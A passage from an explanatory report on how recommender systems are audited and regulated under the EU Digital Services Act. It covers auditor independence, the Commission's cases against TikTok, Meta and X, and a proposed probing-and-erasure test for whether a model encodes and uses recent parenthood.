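The two figures are compatible because one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 75 obligations, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, its chance of avoiding them all would be 0.94⁷⁵, or about 1%. But negative conclusions tend to cluster. Of the 75 obligations BDO covered at X, 51 received a positive conclusion, with or without comments, and 14 concerned situations that hadn't arisen. BDO declined to test the other ten, over which the Commission was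 investigating X. Those ten alone made the overall opinion negative, so that opinion doesn't mean X's recommender failed a test.

In the newest round of reports, most of which platforms had published by 1 December 2026, auditors continued to avoid areas under investigation. Scott and Jahangir (2026) give two examples in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. KPMG didn't assess some of TikTok's transparency obligations or its protection of minors. Deloitte didn't assess how the shopping site Shein explains its recommenders and lets users change them.

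Auditors withhold conclusions about some recommender systems because, they say, regulators hold confidential evidence that auditors can't see. That may justify withholding a legal conclusion, but auditors could still test the systems and publish the results. The public currently gets the least information about the systems that regulators consider most suspect.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

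A platform chooses and pays its auditor. Article 37 limits the conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the result. An auditor also can't sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, or audit it for more than ten years in a row. But these rules don't stop a platform from replacing an auditor whose conclusions it dislikes.

FTI Consulting's first audit of X was relatively critical and included negative opinions in areas that the Commission was investigating, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X then hired BDO, which declined to judge such areas. X may have had ordinary reasons to change firms, and the change doesn't prove that it was punishing FTI or that BDO was lenient. But auditors could infer from it that criticizing a client risks losing that client. BDO also had to assess its own independence,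 because the rules on auditors are among the obligations it audits.

Solarova and colleagues mention several alternatives, including rotating audit firms and independent, state-funded auditing bodies. A public body that assigned auditors and collected their fees from platforms would also prevent platforms from choosing their own auditors, though it would need enough specialists to test a large recommender.

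### What regulators can demand

Regulators have stronger powers than auditors. Under Article 40(3), the Commission or the national regulator where a platform is based can require it to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, including recommenders. Article 69 lets the Commission inspect a company's premises, demand access to its algorithms, and require it to explain how it handles data. Under Article 72, the Commission can order access to databases and algorithms, require a company to keep relevant documents, and appoint outside experts.

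A demand for an explanation, like a question to an engineer in court, can only reveal what the company already knows. If nobody there has tested whether the embeddings encode parenthood, the company can answer honestly without mentioning parenthood. The power to appoint experts is more useful because the experts could run the probe themselves. The Commission also has technical specialists at its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. An order to keep documents might not cover model snapshots, so a regulator that wants to test a past model should name them in the order.

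X reported no requests under Article 40(3) during the period that BDO examined. Regulators could still have questioned X under their other powers.

### Cases against recommenders

The clearest case so far is the Commission's preliminary finding, announced on 6 November 2026, that TikTok's For You feed breaches the DSA because of its "rabbit hole effect" (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The Commission argues that TikTok didn't adequately assess the risk that the feed would keep serving videos about subjects such as depression or body image to people who engage with them. It also considers TikTok's safeguards ineffective and wants the company to redesign the feed (Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and can contest the findings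 before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission's charge is about the risk to users and what TikTok did to reduce it, so the Commission doesn't need to prove that TikTok's model has inferred anyone's depression. This makes the charge easier to prove than a claim about embeddings, because a model that only predicts how long people will watch could produce the same feed as one that infers depression. But a redesign could satisfy the Commission without settling whether the model can identify people with depression.

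Officials also want TikTok to give more weight to explicit signals, such as "not interested", than to what people watch. One of them said only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the feed without profiling, according to *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026) ("EU accuses TikTok of developing an algorithm that creates 'rabbit holes'"), a report on the Armenian site mitk.am. If the figure is right, a platform could comply fully with Article 38 and change what only two in every thousand users see. People may prefer the personalised feed, or they may not know they have a choice.

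In July the Commission had reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram, in an investigation into addictive design that covers their "highly personalised recommender systems" (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026)).

The Commission's proceedings against X cover the risks of its recommender and its move to a Grok-based system. A related investigation concerns sexualised images of real people that users made with the Grok chatbot. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that the DSA's rules on systemic risk should have helped prevent these images, and treats the investigation as a test of whether the law works in practice. Scott and Jahangir report that the investigation was still open on 1 December, and that X's latest risk assessment treated such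 images mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere. An auditor could notice that emphasis by reading the assessment, but would have to test Grok to find out how easily it makes such images.

X has made more progress on transparency. After the Commission found it in breach, X proposed changes to meet its transparency duties and give researchers access to data, and the Commission accepted the plan in July (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)).

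inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht* reports that by early December the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings of DSA breaches but had fined only three companies: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). The Commission tells critics of its pace that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines.

Outsiders can find it hard to judge this work. The Commission refused a journalist's request for X's 2023 risk assessment, citing its own investigation, X's commercial interests and, later, the independent audit. The European Ombudsman found maladministration because the Commission had relied on a general presumption of secrecy instead of analysing whether it could release the report.

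### Proposals for better audits

Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, a paper for the think tank interface, proposed an audit based on risk scenarios. They warned that a lack of clear guidelines could lead to "audit-washing", where platforms use audits to legitimise their practices. They also predicted that auditors would mostly check whether platforms had carried out risk assessments, not how good the assessments were.

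This audit process has four steps. The auditor first studies the platform and brings together people with relevant knowledge, including its developers and representatives of affected users. The auditor then turns a broad risk into a specific scenario. For example, "harm to mental well-being" becomes the hypothesis that a timeline shows a young adult in a personal crisis too much content about self-harm. Next, the auditor chooses ways to measure it, such as surveys, tests of code or scripted accounts. Finally, the auditor publishes a report that others can reproduce, with recommendations.

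This would make audits far more specific, because an auditor would have to check whether Maya's feed changes in a particular way instead of whether the company has a policy. It would also let people compare the same scenario across platforms or from year to year. But someone still has to think of the scenario, and showing that a feed contains harmful videos doesn't establish that it made anyone ill, as Meßmer and Degeling acknowledge.

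Solarova and colleagues object that the approach still relies on conventional techniques, such as reviewing code and documents. This objection is only partly fair, because the process also allows for scripted accounts. They propose making such accounts central, by simulating users and analysing how the recommender responds. This would catch changes in behaviour that a review of documents misses, but it couldn't find a trait that the model encodes but doesn't use.

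More access would not solve this problem by itself, because an auditor with every parameter, log and embedding would still need to decide what counts as parenthood, what to change in the model, and how large an effect must be to matter.

### A procedure for one trait

Suppose the question is "does this model encode and use recent parenthood?" An auditor could combine the tests from earlier sections as follows.

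1. Fix the definition. A recent parent could be someone who has had or adopted a child in the past 90 days and lives with the child. The auditor also has to decide in advance which recommendations to count. Life insurance videos are a better choice than baby videos, which may only reflect what someone has already watched.
2. Recruit consenting users. The auditor might recruit 2,000 recent parents and 2,000 other people. The second group should include people whom a model could mistake for new parents, such as night nurses, grandparents and people who sell prams.
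3. Freeze the model. The operator saves the model, each participant's embedding, and everything else needed to replay their requests. The auditor replays some real requests to confirm that the frozen system reproduces the feeds that people saw.
4. Probe. The auditor trains simple and powerful probes on half of the participants and tests them on the rest. They cover both the stored embeddings and the internal numbers of the ranking model. The same probes on raw histories show whether the model has made the trait easier to read.
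5. Intervene. The auditor erases the trait wherever a probe found it, then trains a fresh probe to check that it has gone. Erasing other directions of similar strength provides a comparison. The auditor should also erase something the system is known to use, such as language, to confirm that the method can detect an effect.
6. Measure the feed. The auditor reruns the saved requests with and without the erasure and counts the life insurance videos. If participants agree, a random half of the recent parents could then use the altered system for two weeks, because a replay doesn't capture how their reactions would change later recommendations.
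7. Repeat after retraining. The auditor needs new probes, because the old directions may no longer mean the same thing. It also needs new participants, because after 90 days the original ones are no longer recent parents.

### What would count as a pass

The auditor should set a separate threshold for each half of the question before testing. For encoding, the operator might pass if the best probe's balanced accuracy plus its margin of error is below 55%. With 1,000 recent parents and 1,000 other people in the test group, the margin is about 2.2 percentage points for scores near 50%, so the probe would have to score below about 52.8%.

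In a test of whether the recommender uses an inference that someone is a parent, the operator might pass if erasing that inference changes the number of life insurance videos by less than one per 1,000 recommendations. The whole 95% confidence interval for the change has to lie within that limit, because otherwise an operator could pass by running a test too small to detect an effect.

| Possible result | Probe's balanced accuracy | Change in life insurance videos per 1,000 | Encoding | Use |
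|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% (49–53%) | Nothing found to erase | Pass | Pass, if the probes were powerful enough |
| B | 84% (82–86%) | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3) | Fail | Pass |
| C | 84% (82–86%) | −7.0 (−7.9 to −6.1) | Fail | Fail |
| D | 84% (82–86%) | −0.5 (−4.0 to 3.0) | Fail | Inconclusive |

A recommender that learns from viewing histories would probably fail the test for encoding, since recent parents watch recognisably different videos. Result B may therefore be the best an operator can realistically achieve. It would support the claim that the model doesn't use parenthood to recommend life insurance, but not the claim that the company's data reveals nothing about who has a baby.

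The DSA sets neither threshold. A regulator or an independent panel should set them, because an operator that chose them could make the test as easy as it liked. The regulator or panel might allow a larger effect for cookery videos than for job advertisements, where being left out can deprive someone of an income.

An operator with result C could remove the trait and repeat the test, or keep using the trait and tell users about it. If the operator had promised not to use parenthood, the regulator would also have evidence that the promise was false.
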